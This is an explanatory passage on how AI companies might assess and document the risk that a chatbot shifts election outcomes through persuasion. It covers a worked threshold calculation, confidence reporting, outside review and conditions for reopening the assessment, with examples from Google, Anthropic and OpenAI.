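| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Route | A campaign uses the chatbot to win votes in a national election through persuasive conversations |
| Evidence | In an experiment with 6,000 people, a conversation shifted voting intentions by 2 points; in a field trial, 1% of the people invited started one |
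| Threshold | The company will not release the model if it could plausibly shift 0.5% of the national vote |
| Probability and confidence | A 0.2% to 4% chance of exceeding the threshold within 12 months; moderate confidence in the persuasion result, low confidence in future exposure |
| Outside review | Two independent groups tested the finished product, saw all the data and could publish their disagreements |
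| Reasons to reopen | More than 5% of voters discuss the election with the chatbot, a new version is clearly more persuasive, or investigators find an operation that reached 100,000 people |

Someone who doubts the conclusion can check it. If 1% of voters have the conversation and it shifts their votes by 2 points, the total shift is 0.02% of the vote, a twenty-fifth of the 0.5% limit. Exposure would have to reach 25% before the model crossed that limit, so reopening the assessment at 5% leaves a reasonable margin. A critic might reply that the experiment tested the wrong tactics or that the limit is too high for a country with close elections, and both arguments would be useful to have before the release.

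The company would need a separate entry for each route, because evidence that few voters want to talk to a campaign's chatbot can't be used to judge whether the model can break into a voter register.

Assessors should report their confidence along with the probability, because the same number can rest on very different evidence. If a 1% estimate draws on several field experiments, one surprising result should change it little, but if the estimate is mostly a guess, the same result might justify raising it to 10%.

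Outside reviewers are especially valuable when a company keeps part of its reasoning secret. Google, for example, could show independent experts its unpublished alert level for manipulation and ask whether it is sensible. According to the GovAI analysis, Google doesn't specify when it would involve outsiders or what it would show them, whereas Anthropic has promised external review of its risk reports under certain conditions. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to employees', and Amodei wants the law to require them.

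A company should also set conditions for reopening its judgement, because both the model and its use change after release. OpenAI requires its written justifications to include foreseeable conditions under which they may no longer hold. It also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, though it can skip an update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. Six months can be longer than an election campaign, so a company should also review its judgement before major elections.

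Google reassesses a new version of a model when it finds a meaningful increase in ability, which it judges partly from the model's size and its scores on general tests. These may not predict persuasiveness well, since Hackenburg and colleagues found a 3.5-point gap in persuasiveness between two versions of GPT-4o. A persuasion experiment with about a thousand people for each new version would usually detect a difference that large.
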